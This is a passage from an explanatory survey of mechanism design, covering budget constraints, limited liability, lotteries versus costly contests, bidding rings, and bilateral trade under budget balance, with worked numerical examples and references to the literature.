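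- High-budget bidders with values only slightly above that cut-off also bid L, though they could pay more.
- High-budget bidders with values above a second, higher cut-off bid H.

Under ordinary rules, a richer bidder could beat everyone tied at L by bidding a penny more. Under the modified rule, it must either share the tie or pay at least δ more. This gives poorer bidders a better chance and pushes richer ones to pay more. Pai and Vohra find that lump-sum subsidies to poorer bidders don't raise revenue in the best auction, so arguments for such subsidies depend on the seller using some other auction. They assume the same conditions on the distribution of values as before, and further pooling may be necessary if those conditions don't hold.

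### A large population and a divisible good

Richter (2019), in *Mechanism Design With Budget Constraints and a Population of Agents*, studies the sale of a divisible good to a continuum of people with private values and private budgets, with no limit on how much one person can buy. The revenue-maximising mechanism is simply a single price per unit if values and budgets are independent, virtual values do not fall as a person's value rises, and the density of values does not increase with value.

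For example, suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the average budget is 0.2, and there is half a unit of the good per person. At a price p, everyone with a value above p spends their whole budget and everyone else buys nothing, so demand per person is 0.2(1 − p)/p. Demand equals supply at a price of about 0.29. Among buyers with values above that price, the quantity each gets depends only on their budget, so a buyer with a value of 0.3 gets as much as one with a value of 0.9 and the same budget.

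This differs from Che and Gale's rising schedule because the supply constraint is different. With a single buyer, each type can get at most one unit. In a population, only the total is fixed, so the seller can give more to some people by giving less to others, and each unit has the same opportunity cost.

A planner who wants the good to go to those who value it most also sets a single price, but a higher one, and returns the revenue to everyone in equal payments. In the example, the price rises to 0.46 and each person receives 0.23. The average value that recipients place on the good, weighted by quantity, rises from 0.64 to 0.73. The planner could get the same result by giving everyone an equal share of the good and letting them trade.

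### Suppliers who can walk away

On the supply side, the usual problem is that a supplier can't be made to bear a loss. In the running example, this stops the regulator from selling the project to the firm before the firm learns its cost.

Suppose the law limits the firm's loss to ℓ. The regulator can use the Baron and Myerson schedule and charge a fee of ℓ in advance. Up to ℓ = 0.108, the firm's average rent under that schedule, each extra unit of permitted loss raises the regulator's payoff by one unit. Beyond that, the firm would refuse a higher fee, so the regulator uses the extra permitted loss to order more from high-cost firms, and it reaches the efficient quantities at ℓ = 0.193. If the firm can walk away after learning its cost, ℓ is zero and the regulator gets only its Baron and Myerson payoff. The firm keeps a larger rent, but every type still has its own contract, so limited liability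 does not by itself lead to pooling.

Limited liability also weakens schemes that use correlated information. Suppose the firm's cost is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The regulator will later learn whether a similar project elsewhere had a high or low cost, and this signal matches the firm's own cost 80% of the time. The regulator can add a bet to the contract for the high-cost firm. A firm that takes this contract wins y if the signal is high and loses 4y if it is low. On average, a high-cost firm breaks even on the bet, while a low-cost firm that claims a high cost loses 3y because it wins only 20% of the time.

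A low-cost firm that lies would save 1 on each of the q₂ units ordered from a high-cost firm, so a bet with 3y = q₂ removes its reason to lie. With S(q) = 2√q, the efficient q₂ is 0.25, and the firm must be able to lose 1/3 on the bet. The regulator then gets the efficient quantities and leaves no rent. If the signal were right only 60% of the time, the firm would have to be able to lose 3/4. With no limit on losses, even a very weak signal would be enough to get this result.

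Demougin and Garvie took up the case of bounded penalties in 1991. If the firm in this example can lose at most ℓ, the low-cost firm keeps a rent of q₂ − 0.75ℓ when that is positive. The regulator's response depends on ℓ:

| Largest permitted loss ℓ | Order from the high-cost firm | Rent of the low-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 1/3 or more | 0.250 | 0 |

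The low-cost firm produces 1 unit throughout, so the regulator still separates the types. A smaller permitted loss means higher rents or smaller orders.

### When one bonus for everyone is best

Pooling becomes much more common when the agent also makes an effort that the principal, the party offering the contract, can't see. In *Ex post participation constraint in a principal–agent model with adverse selection*, Ollier and Thomas (2013) study an agent who has private information and whose hidden effort affects output only with some probability. The agent must not lose by participating, whatever the outcome. They find that separating the types is never optimal, and that the principal offers every type the same bonus for success, below its efficient level.

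In *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, Gottlieb and Moreira (2022) extend the result to almost any private information about costs and chances of success. They assume that the principal and agent are risk-neutral, that payments to the agent can't be negative, and that some level of effort costs the agent nothing.

For example, suppose success is worth 1 to the principal, and the agent chooses the probability of success, e, at a cost of e²/2 if able and e² if less able. The principal offers two contracts, one with a bonus of 0.5 and no fixed payment, and the other with a bonus of 0.3 and a fixed payment of 0.05. The able agent prefers the first. The less able agent prefers the second and chooses e = 0.15, which gives the principal an expected profit of 0.055.

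If the principal withdraws the second contract, the less able agent takes the first, since it still can't lose money. If it kept e at 0.15, its expected pay would fall from 0.095 to 0.075, because it had been choosing the contract that paid more at that level of effort. But the larger bonus leads it to raise e to 0.25, and each extra success leaves the principal 0.5 after the bonus. The principal's profit from this agent rises to 0.125.

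Gottlieb and Moreira's proof for two possible outcomes shows that if every bonus in a menu is below the value of success, the principal gains by keeping only the contract with the largest bonus. Screening is expensive because the principal has to attract agents to the smaller bonus with a positive fixed payment. Without limited liability, the principal could instead charge a fee for the larger bonus, and agents who thought they were unlikely to succeed would choose the smaller bonus to avoid the fee.

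With three or more outcomes, a single contract is optimal if all types agree on which of any two contracts gives stronger incentives. Gottlieb and Moreira call the formal condition multiplicative separability, and show that the result generally still holds when the condition is slightly violated. If higher output is also stronger evidence of high effort, and the principal's profit is not allowed to fall as output rises, the best single contract is one in which the principal holds debt, receiving all output up to a fixed amount while the agent keeps the rest. They also apply the model to a regulated firm with random costs, and find conditions under which the best contract is a price cap.

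### Where screening survives

A menu of contracts can still be optimal if effort improves different outcomes for different types. One of Gottlieb and Moreira's examples has three outcomes and two types, and effort costs each type 1/2. Effort raises the probability of the middle outcome from 1/4 to 1/2 for one type, and raises the probability of the best outcome from 1/4 to 1/2 for the other. The principal offers one contract that pays 2 for the middle outcome and another that pays 2 for the best, at an expected cost of 1 per agent. A single contract that motivated both types would have to pay 2 for either outcome, at an expected cost of 1.5 per agent.

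Screening also remains possible if the principal can observe effort. In a second example, one type has an effort cost of 1 and succeeds with probability 2/3 if he works. The other has an effort cost of 2/3 and succeeds with probability 1/3. The principal pays the first type 3/2 for success and the second a flat wage of 2/3. Neither type earns a rent, and neither would gain by taking the other's contract. If effort were hidden, a flat wage would give the agent no reason to work.

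Risk aversion also weakens the case for a single contract. A smaller bonus insures a risk-averse agent, so removing it from the menu may cost more than it saves.

Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, find screening and pooling in the same contract. They take the Baron and Myerson firm and add a fixed cost that the firm can reduce through hidden effort. This effort is unrelated to the unit cost, so without limited liability the buyer could deal with effort and unit cost separately, by letting the firm keep the whole saving and charging for this in advance. With limited liability, only a firm with enough rent from its low unit cost can afford the charge.

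The most efficient firms therefore produce the Baron and Myerson quantities and make the efficient effort. Less efficient firms make less effort but produce more than the Baron and Myerson quantities, because larger orders raise their rents, which can fund stronger incentives. Even the highest-cost firm gets some rent, because the first small amount is well worth paying. If effort e costs e²/2, a rent of 0.005 supports an effort of 0.1.

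The buyer no longer tries to drive the highest-cost firm's rent to zero, so it has no reason to distort that firm's quantity. In the running example, the order from a firm with a cost of 2 would rise from 0.111 to 0.25. If firms with slightly lower costs still had smaller orders than that, quantity would rise with cost, which incentive compatibility forbids. The buyer therefore has to give the least efficient firms the same quantity, even where the usual conditions would allow complete separation. Under a budget cap, the pooling is instead among the most efficient firms.

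## Why can a lottery beat screening when payments are wasted?

In the mechanisms so far, somebody received what the agents paid, but when people queue for free concert tickets, the hours they spend in line go to no one. Waiting can still separate types, since someone who wants a ticket more will wait longer, but a designer who cares about the people in the queue counts those hours as a loss. Such a designer maximises the residual surplus, and often does best by ignoring private information and holding a lottery.

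Suppose two people want one ticket. The first values it at v₁ and the second at a smaller amount, v₂. In a second-price auction, the first person wins and pays v₂. If nobody receives that payment, their combined gain is v₁ − v₂. A coin toss requires no payment and gives them (v₁ + v₂)/2 on average. As Hartline and Roughgarden point out, the auction does better only if v₁ is more than three times v₂.

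### The hazard-rate test

The designer doesn't know the values, only their distribution F. Let x(v) be the probability that an agent with value v gets the good, and suppose for now that the lowest possible value is zero. Incentive compatibility determines the agent's rent, just as it did for bidders who pay in money:

U(v) = ∫ x(s) ds, with s running from 0 to v.

Here the agents' rents add up to the residual surplus, so the designer wants them to be as large as possible, unlike the regulator in earlier sections, who treated rent as a cost.

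Giving agents with value s a slightly better chance raises the rent of everyone with a higher value, and these agents make up a share 1 − F(s) of the population. The expected rent is therefore ∫ x(s)(1 − F(s)) ds. Multiplying and dividing by the density turns this into an average over types:

E[U(v)] = E[x(v)(1 − F(v))/f(v)].

When payments are wasted, the virtual value is (1 − F)/f, the inverse of the hazard rate. If the hazard rate falls as v rises, the virtual value rises, and the designer should always give the good to the agent who values it most. If the hazard rate rises with v, the virtual value falls, and the designer would like to favour agents with low values, which incentive compatibility forbids. Ironing then flattens the entire virtual value to its average, which equals the mean value. Every agent has the same ironed virtual value, so a lottery is optimal.

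In *Optimal mechanism design when both allocative inefficiency and expenditure inefficiency matter*, Yoon (2011) attributes the result to how common high values are. If the hazard rate rises with value, people with high values are relatively common and spend heavily to beat one another. If it falls, they are scarce, so they face less competition, and it matters more that one of them gets the good.

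The table shows three cases with two agents and one good.

| Distribution of values | Hazard rate | Winner's average value in an auction | Wasted payments | Surplus from the auction | Surplus from a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Rising | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | Constant | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| F = 1 − (1 + v)⁻³ | Falling | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

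With uniform values, the auction raises the average value of the recipient by 1/6 but wastes 1/3 in payments. With exponential values, (1 − F)/f is 1 for every type, so every mechanism that always hands out the good yields exactly 1. In the third case, (1 − F)/f is (1 + v)/3, which rises with v, and screening raises the recipient's average value by more than it wastes in payments.

The same figures apply to a queue or contest in which losers also make wasted payments. The rent formula depends only on who gets the good, so total waste is the same whether only the winner pays or everyone does.

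According to Yoon, the uniform, normal and logistic distributions have rising hazard rates, while the Pareto distribution has a falling one. The gamma family can have either, depending on a shape parameter c that is also its mean and variance. A lottery is optimal at c = 2 and a contest at c = 1/2, even though the variance is larger at c = 2. Relative to the mean, however, the standard deviation is twice as large at c = 1/2.

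### When a lottery is exactly optimal

A rising hazard rate is sufficient for a lottery but not necessary. Chakravarty and Kaplan (2009), in *Optimal Allocation without Transfer Payments*, give the exact condition. When a unit of payment costs every agent the same, it amounts to the following. Suppose the designer hands out goods at random among people willing to bear a cost of v. Their average value is E[V | V ≥ v], compared with a mean of μ in the whole population. A lottery open to everyone is optimal if and only if

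E[V | V ≥ v] − μ ≤ v for every v.

In words, no entry cost may raise the average value of the recipients by more than the cost itself.

As in the test for a single contract under a fixed fund, it is enough to check single steps. Here a step gives everyone with a value above some v a slightly better chance of getting a good and charges them v per unit of probability. For each good handed out this way, the agents keep E[V | V ≥ v] − v on average, compared with μ under a free lottery.

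The condition doesn't depend on the number of goods or agents. Chakravarty and Kaplan prove more generally that the set of types the designer should pool doesn't depend on how scarce the goods are. A shortage of tickets alone therefore doesn't justify making fans queue, though it may put more pressure on the designer to find the keenest ones.

The condition also covers cases where the lowest value is above zero, in which the hazard-rate test can give the wrong answer. Suppose we add 1 to every value in the third case of the table. The hazard rate still falls throughout, and an auction between two agents still yields 0.6, since only the gap between their values matters, but a lottery now yields 1.5. Every agent would be willing to pay at least 1, so the auction makes the winner waste that much without helping to sort the agents. The best mechanism makes only the 1.1% of types with the highest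 values compete for priority, and yields 1.508. Yoon notes in a footnote that the falling-hazard result requires the lowest value to be zero, and Chakravarty and Kaplan include this requirement in their condition for a contest. Chakravarty and Kaplan also show that if values have an upper limit, adding a large enough common amount to all of them makes a lottery optimal.

*Born to wait?* (Huang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) used values of this kind in a laboratory experiment. Groups of five or seven people competed for two or three appointment slots, and each person's value for a slot was equally likely to be any whole number from 400 to 600 points. Participants could earn 35 points for each correct answer in a counting task, but not while they queued. Even if two slots always went to the two people in a group of five who valued them most, the average winner's value would rise only from 500 to 550,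 so theory strongly favours the lottery.

Time lost in the queue was by far the largest source of inefficiency, and the lottery almost eliminated it. The queue didn't allocate the slots better than the lottery. Most participants queued either for a few seconds or for nearly the whole time, with little regard for how much they valued a slot. When participants could choose between a queue and a lottery, most chose the lottery.

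### Mixtures of competition and luck

For some distributions, the best mechanism uses a lottery among some types and competition among others. For example, let F(v) = √v for values between 0 and 1. The virtual value is 2(√v − v), which rises up to v = 1/4 and then falls. With two agents, an auction and a lottery both yield an expected surplus of 1/3 after subtracting payments.

A small entry cost is worthwhile here because it deters many people who barely value the good. A cost of 1/16 deters a quarter of the population and raises the average value of the rest from 0.333 to 0.438, a gain of 0.104 for a cost of 0.0625. This is the best cut-off. The optimal rule treats all values above 1/16 as a tie and lets agents below that level compete only if nobody is above it. With two agents, it yields a surplus of 0.368. Chakravarty and Kaplan work through the same case with all values halved, but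 the surplus they report should also be halved.

A designer can run this mechanism as a contest with a cap on effort. If everyone pays what they bid, the cap is about 0.029. Agents with values above 1/16 all bid the cap, and those below bid at most 0.005. The bids follow the same pattern as in the all-pay auction with equal budgets, but here the designer chooses to impose the limit because the effort saved outweighs the loss from misallocation.

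With three agents, the auction yields 0.3, the lottery still yields 1/3, and the best mechanism yields 0.374 with the same cut-off. Yoon also considers a designer who sees only the ranking of the agents' efforts. The most this designer can achieve is 0.35, by tossing a coin between the two agents who try hardest.

If the virtual value falls first and then rises, the designer should hold a lottery among low types and let high types compete for priority. Chakravarty and Kaplan compare this to the New York marathon, where runners can earn a place with a qualifying time or by completing enough sanctioned races, and a lottery allocates the remaining places. For a contest with a cap on effort, they cite Wimbledon tennis, which sells some tickets through an early ballot and others to people who queue. The Wimbledon example fits only if entering a ballot six months ahead takes more effort than standing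 in line. They assume it does, but that seems doubtful.

### What the designer knows about the agents

The designer may have public information about the agents, such as their age or medical condition. Condorelli (2012), in *What money can't buy*, lets agents have different distributions of values and lets the goods differ in quality. If every hazard rate rises with value, the designer should give the better goods to the agents with higher expected values. For example, suppose one agent's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and another's is uniform between 0 and 1.2. Always giving a single good to the second agent yields 0.6, while a fair lottery yields 0.55. So the designer should use what it already knows without making the agents spend anything to reveal more. If hazard rates fall with value and the agents look alike to the designer, the goods go to those who bear the highest costs. An earlier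 version of the paper, with the same title, measures an agent's value by the longest time it would wait in line.

Some people also lose less by waiting than others do, so the person who waits longest may not be the one who wants the good most. Chakravarty and Kaplan give two examples that would look the same to anyone watching the queue. In both, there are two agents and one good, and each agent's type θ is uniform between 0 and 1.

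| Value of the good | Cost of an hour | Longest wait the agent would accept | Surplus from a contest | Surplus from a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | (1 − θ)² | θ/(1 − θ)² hours | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| θ(1 − θ) | (1 − θ)³ | θ/(1 − θ)² hours | 0.125 | 0.167 |

In both examples, higher types wait longer, and by the same number of hours. In the first, they also value the good more. In the second, the highest types barely value the good and wait only because their time is worth almost nothing to them. The designer can't tell from data on how long people queue which example applies.

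### When part of the payment reaches someone

Payments are often only partly wasted. Preparing a grant proposal may improve the research, for instance, and part of an entry fee may fund something useful. Suppose a share β of every payment benefits someone the designer cares about, so that only 1 − β is lost. The expected payment is E[x(v)(v − (1 − F)/f)], so the virtual value becomes

βv + (1 − β)(1 − F(v))/f(v).

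This is Yoon's formula with 1 − β as the wasted share. When β = 1, it equals v, so the designer wants the agent with the highest value to win. When β = 0, it again equals the inverse hazard rate.

For uniform values, the expression is 1 − β + (2β − 1)v, which rises with v only if β is above 1/2. An auction between two agents yields a surplus of (1 + β)/3, and a lottery yields 1/2. So the best mechanism switches directly from complete pooling to complete separation as β rises past 1/2. At β = 1/2, every rule that always hands out the good yields the same surplus.

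Other distributions have a more gradual transition. The exact test for a lottery becomes

E[V | V ≥ v] − μ ≤ (1 − β)v for every v,

because only the wasted part of the entry cost now counts against screening. If F(v) = v², so that high values are more common than low ones, the lottery remains optimal until β reaches 2/3. Above that, the designer lets agents with high values compete but continues to pool the lowest values as long as any part of the payment is wasted. If the hazard rate falls and the lowest value is zero, as in the third case of the first table, full screening is optimal for every β.

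### How much surplus is lost

A designer who can use ordinary money can give the good to the person who values it most without wasting anything, since the seller's gain offsets the buyer's payment. With uniform values, a lottery always yields at least half of the surplus this designer achieves. With exponential values, the loss grows with the number of agents. If 100 people want one good and their values have a mean of 1, the highest value is about 5.19 on average, but every mechanism with wasted payments yields at most 1.

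Hartline and Roughgarden prove that, with n agents and k identical goods, the best mechanism with wasted payments always secures at least a fraction of order 1/(1 + log(n/k)) of the full surplus, and that no better guarantee is possible. A free lottery can guarantee only k/n of the full surplus.

The proof uses a mechanism that needs no knowledge of F. Suppose n and k are powers of 2. The designer picks a group size at random from k, 2k, 4k, ..., n, then draws lots for the goods among that many of the agents with the highest values. Each winner pays the highest value outside the group. A larger group lowers the price but sorts the agents less well. When the group doubles, the top half of the new group still gets half of the goods on average, and each of those winners gains at least the amount by which the price fell. Over all group sizes, these gains add up to at least half of the full surplus,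 so a size picked at random yields on average at least that total divided by the number of sizes. For one good and 1,024 agents there are 11 sizes, so the agents keep at least 1/22 of the full surplus, compared with the 1/1,024 guaranteed by a lottery among all the agents.

For two agents and one good, Hartline and Roughgarden propose holding a second-price auction with probability 1/3 and a lottery with probability 2/3. The expected surplus is

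⅓(v₁ − v₂) + ⅔ · ½(v₁ + v₂) = ⅔v₁.

A designer who knows nothing about the distribution can secure exactly two thirds of the higher value, whatever the two values are. With uniform values this is 0.444, compared with 0.5 for the optimal lottery.

### Should a coordinator tell likely losers not to compete?

In a contest, losers spend effort for nothing. *Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling* (Li and Qiu, 2023) shows that a coordinator often can't reduce the total waste by asking everyone for a private report, identifying the likely winner, and advising the others to save their effort. If only the winner makes an effort, the coordinator has to demand more of it to deter agents from falsely claiming a high type. In the standard model, this extra effort offsets what the losers save, which is why a second-price auction and an all-pay contest waste the same amount.

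Coordination can make matters worse if some types find it harder than others to produce a signal, such as a test score. In an example from Li and Qiu, two agents each value an item at 1, and each has a type θ of 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. A signal up to θ is free, and a higher signal s costs ½(s − θ)². The designer wants the higher type to win, with ties broken at random.

In an ordinary contest, a high type sends a signal of 1 and expects a payoff of 0.625. In Li and Qiu's coordinated scheme, only the winner sends a costly signal, but a high-type winner must send √2, and a high type's expected payoff falls to 0.437. A low type gets 0.25 either way. The high type's payoff is lower partly because Li and Qiu require the scheme to deter lying whatever the rival's type. If it only has to deter lying on average, a signal of about 1.15 is enough and a high type gets 0.589, still less than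 in the contest.

A larger signal reduces the high type's relative advantage. The high type bears a quarter of the cost that a low type would bear at a signal of 1, but almost a third at 1.15. Deterring low types therefore wastes less when every high type must send a moderate signal than when only winners send a large one.

Li and Qiu prove that the contest format is at least as good for every type whenever higher types would accept a higher certain signal than lower types would in place of the same random one. If higher types would accept a lower certain signal, coordination can help. Suppose sending a signal s lowers a low type's payoff by s + s² and a high type's by only s. With the same values and probabilities, a high type gets 0.384 in the contest and 0.407 if only winners have to send the signal.

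All these schemes rest on the assumption that the higher type should win. In Li and Qiu's example, both types value the item equally, so a designer who cared only about residual surplus would toss a coin and give each agent 0.5 on average.

### Bidding rings

Bidders who collude face the same problem as this designer, because money paid to the auctioneer is lost to the ring, just as hours in a queue are lost to the people waiting. In *Bidding rings*, McAfee and McMillan (1992) call a ring whose members can't pay each other a weak cartel. They found that such a ring can do no better than have all its members submit identical bids, so that the auctioneer's tie-breaking rule picks the winner, in effect by lottery.

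Suppose two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1 in an auction with no reserve price. If they compete, they keep 1/3 between them and the seller gets 1/3. If they instead both bid zero and the auctioneer picks the winner at random, they keep 1/2 and the seller gets nothing. By the hazard-rate test, identical bids are best for colluding bidders if the hazard rate rises with value. With the falling hazard rate of the third case above, they do better by competing, which leaves them 0.6. A reserve price doesn't change the test because it doesn't change the hazard rate at values above the reserve.

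This calculation assumes that the bidders agree before they learn their values. Bidders who already know their values may disagree about whether to collude. For example, if values have density 2(1 − v), low values are more common and the hazard rate rises. A ring of two then yields 0.333 on average, compared with 0.267 from competition. But a bidder with a value above 0.634 expects to gain more by competing, so about 13% of bidders would refuse to join.

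Condorelli, in *Weak Cartels at Standard Auctions*, shows that bidders who know their values can find an agreement without side payments that benefits some types and hurts none, unless the density of values falls throughout. Che, Condorelli and Kim (2018), in *Weak cartels and collusion-proof auctions*, similarly show that the efficient auction and the revenue-maximising auction are both open to this kind of collusion unless F is concave for every bidder, which means that no bidder's density ever rises.

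A ring whose members can pay one another does not need a lottery. McAfee and McMillan found that such a ring in effect auctions the good again among its members. With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1] and no reserve price, the member with the higher value gets the good, the money stays in the ring, and the members' expected total surplus is 2/3.

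## Does balancing the budget itself force pooling?

Payments must sum to zero when the members of a bidding ring pay one another, when heirs divide an estate, or when a buyer and seller deal directly. Whether a balanced budget leads to pooling depends mostly on what else the mechanism has to do, in particular whether telling the truth must be an agent's best choice only on average or no matter what the other agents report.

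### Payments that balance without pooling

Suppose two heirs must decide who gets a painting that neither yet owns. Their values for it are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the painting goes to the heir who values it more, its average value to the recipient is 2/3.

d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), found payments that achieve this with a balanced budget. Each agent receives the value that the others can expect from the decision, given that agent's report, and the other agents share the cost equally. An heir who reports x leaves the painting to the other heir whenever the other's value is above x, which is worth ∫ s ds = (1 − x²)/2 on average, with s running from x to 1. Each heir receives this amount for its own report and pays the corresponding amount for the other's. So the heir with the higher value, x_H, pays the one with the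 lower value, x_L,

(x_H² − x_L²)/2.

For example, with values of 0.8 and 0.5, the payment is 0.195. An heir with value v who reports r wins with probability r and expects a payoff of vr − r²/2 + 1/6, which is largest at r = v. Different types have different chances of winning and different expected payments, so there is no pooling, and the heirs keep the full 2/3 between them.

The method works for any number of agents and any collective decision, as long as the agents' types are independent. The part of an agent's payoff that depends on its report is then its own value from the decision plus the expected value to everyone else. Since the efficient decision maximises that sum, the agent has no reason to lie. When each agent has finitely many types, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet can replace independence with a weaker condition on beliefs.

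Whether these payments lead agents to report truthfully depends heavily on what the agents believe. If the heir with a value of 0.8 finds out that the other has reported 0.5, they can report 0.51, still win, and pay 0.005 instead of 0.195. An heir with mistaken beliefs may also misreport. Suppose an heir overestimates how common high values are and believes that F(x) = x². Their expected payoff from reporting r is then (v − ½)r² plus a constant, so they report 1 if their value is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

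### When the seller already owns the good

Now suppose that one heir already owns the painting and can refuse to take part. Let s be the owner's value for the painting and b the other heir's. Under the payments above, the owner expects s²/2 + 1/6 from taking part, while keeping the painting is worth s, so any owner with a value above about 0.18 would refuse.

A fixed payment from the buyer to the owner doesn't solve the problem. An owner with a value of 1 needs another 1/3 to take part, but a buyer with a value of 0 expects to gain only 1/6 and would refuse to pay more than that, which leaves a shortfall of 1/6.

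Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other payments can make up the difference. If the ranges of possible values overlap and every value in them has positive density, no mechanism with a balanced budget trades exactly when the buyer values the good more and leaves every type willing to take part. This holds even if truth-telling and participation only have to be worthwhile on average. When both ranges start at 0 and end at 1, the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible is

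∫ (1 − F_B(t))F_S(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

This integral is also the expected gain from trade. To get honest reports from both sides, the mechanism in effect has to give each trader the whole gain from their trade, b − s, so the subsidy has to cover the second b − s. In the uniform case, the expected gain and the expected subsidy are both 1/6. Requiring the budget to balance only on average doesn't help, because the subsidy is needed on average too.

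The second-best mechanism gives up some trades to reduce the traders' rents. The buyer's virtual value is 2b − 1 and the seller's virtual cost is 2s. Without a subsidy, the first must be at least as large as the second on average over all trades, so b − s must average at least 1/2. Under efficient trade it averages only 1/3. The best rule drops the least valuable trades until the average reaches 1/2, and lets the good change hands only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. The probability of a gap of size d has density 1 − d, so the expected gain is

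∫ d(1 − d) dd = 9/64, with d running from 1/4 to 1.

Traders can get this result from a simple procedure that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied. The seller and buyer name prices at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12, and the price when they trade is (s + b + ½)/3. Sellers with values above 3/4 and buyers with values below 1/4 never trade, so they are pooled in that sense. Every other type has its own chance of trading and its own expected price. So a balanced budget and voluntary participation together reduce trade but still allow a great deal of separation.

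The theorem can fail without the assumption about densities. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal probability. Every worthwhile trade happens at a fixed price of 2. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however much money they have. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and finds that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect the traders' preferences too strongly.

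Correlated information can also remove the conflict. Kosenok and Severinov (2004), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, show that with three or more agents, efficiency, participation and exact budget balance are compatible for almost all distributions of types, provided no agent has more possible types than the others have combinations of types. The mechanism uses bets to check each agent's report against the others', as the regulator did earlier with a signal from a similar project. Because the budget must balance, another agent has to receive what a losing agent pays, and that agent might lie to make an honest report look false. Kosenok and Severinov's condition on the distribution ensures that for any suspicious pattern of reports, the designer can find an agent who can't have caused it alone.

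All these mechanisms require the designer to know the agents' beliefs. In *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, Hellwig (2021) extends d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments to a population whose tastes depend on a common shock, but finds that a mechanism cannot achieve both full efficiency and budget balance if it must meet even a weak robustness requirement.

### Trading at a posted price

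A designer who doesn't want to rely on beliefs can require truth-telling to be a dominant strategy, meaning it is an agent's best choice whatever the others report. *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) showed that, for trade between one buyer and one seller, this leaves essentially only posted prices, where a price is fixed in advance and trade takes place if both sides accept it.

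In mechanisms without lotteries, a balanced budget forces every trade to happen at the same price. A buyer's payment can depend on its own report only through whether it trades, since otherwise it would choose whichever report let it trade at the lowest price. So a buyer who trades with a seller of type s pays an amount P(s) that only the seller's report can change. Similarly, a seller who trades with a buyer of type b receives an amount R(b) that only the buyer's report can change. With a balanced budget, P(s) = R(b) for every pair that trades. Any seller who ever trades would also trade with the highest-value buyer, so P(s) is the same for all of them.

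Hagerty and Rogerson's proof needed some technical conditions. Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, removed them and allowed for lotteries. The price can then be random, but it still can't respond to the reports. In one of their examples, a random posted price gives the traders the same expected payoffs as a mechanism whose price and chance of trade appear to depend on the reports. In that mechanism, when b is above s, the traders trade with probability b − s at a price of (s + b)/2. A price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls between s and b with the same probability, and when it does, it averages (s + b)/2. Vincent Crawford finds that random posted prices are also the only incentive-compatible mechanisms when traders reason only a limited number of steps ahead and the designer can't observe how many.

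In the uniform case the best fixed price is 1/2. A quarter of all pairs trade, and in those pairs the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by 1/2 on average, so the expected gain is 1/8.

| Rule for trading | Chance of trade | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever b is above s (needs a subsidy) | 0.500 | 1/6, or 0.167 |
| Trade whenever b is at least s + 1/4 | 0.281 | 9/64, or 0.141 |
| Posted price of 1/2 | 0.250 | 1/8, or 0.125 |
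| Price drawn at random between 0 and 1 | 0.167 | 1/12, or 0.083 |

Under the posted price, all sellers with values up to 1/2 get the same terms, as do all buyers with values from 1/2 up. The posted price still achieves three quarters of the possible gain from trade, and about 89% of the gain under the second-best mechanism. More generally, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, some fixed price achieves at least half of the gains available under full information.

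Hagerty and Rogerson assumed that the budget balances exactly. Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal private good allocation*, require only that the mechanism never run a deficit, so it can collect more from the buyer than it pays the seller, though the traders lose the difference. They prove that without lotteries this freedom doesn't help, because a posted price is optimal for every distribution of values.

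To see why, take any such mechanism and let p be the lowest buyer value that leads to trade with a seller whose cost is 0. Buyers with values below p never trade, since a higher seller cost only makes trade harder. A buyer who trades with the zero-cost seller pays at most p, because the buyer could have reported p. The seller receives at least the highest cost at which they could have traded with that buyer, because they could have reported that cost. With no deficit, this highest cost can't be more than p. So in every trade, the seller's cost is at most p and the buyer's value is at least p. Posting the price p would allow all the same trades and lose no money.

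The result depends on ruling out lotteries. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, found a mechanism that produces larger expected gains than any posted price and sometimes collects a surplus.

### Giving a good to one of two agents

Drexl and Kleiner's main result is about two agents who want a good that neither owns, like the heirs at the start. One of them always receives it. Truth-telling must be a dominant strategy, no agent may end up worse off than with nothing, and the payments may never create a deficit. The aim is to maximise residual surplus.

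Write d₁ = 1 if agent 1 gets the good and d₁ = 0 if not. Without lotteries, agent 1's transfer must have the form

p₁(x₁, x₂) = q₁(x₂) − g₁(x₂)d₁(x₁, x₂),

and agent 2's the corresponding form. Here g₁(x₂) is the lowest value with which agent 1 wins against x₂, and agent 1 pays this amount if it wins. The term q₁(x₂) is a rebate that it receives whether or not it wins. The rebate may depend only on the other agent's report.

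A second-price auction between the heirs raises 1/3 on average, and none of this money can be returned to them. If heir 1's value is zero, the auction raises nothing, so heir 1 can't receive a rebate, whatever heir 2 reports. Since heir 1's rebate can't depend on heir 1's own report, it must be zero for all of heir 1's other values too. The same argument applies to heir 2. The surplus is therefore 1/3, as it was when payments were wasted.

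If the hazard rate of each agent's distribution never falls as the value rises, the best mechanism takes one of two forms. In both forms, one agent, who can be either agent 1 or agent 2, keeps the good by default.

- Under a posted price a, agent 2 gets the good and pays a to agent 1 if x₁ is at most a and x₂ is at least a.
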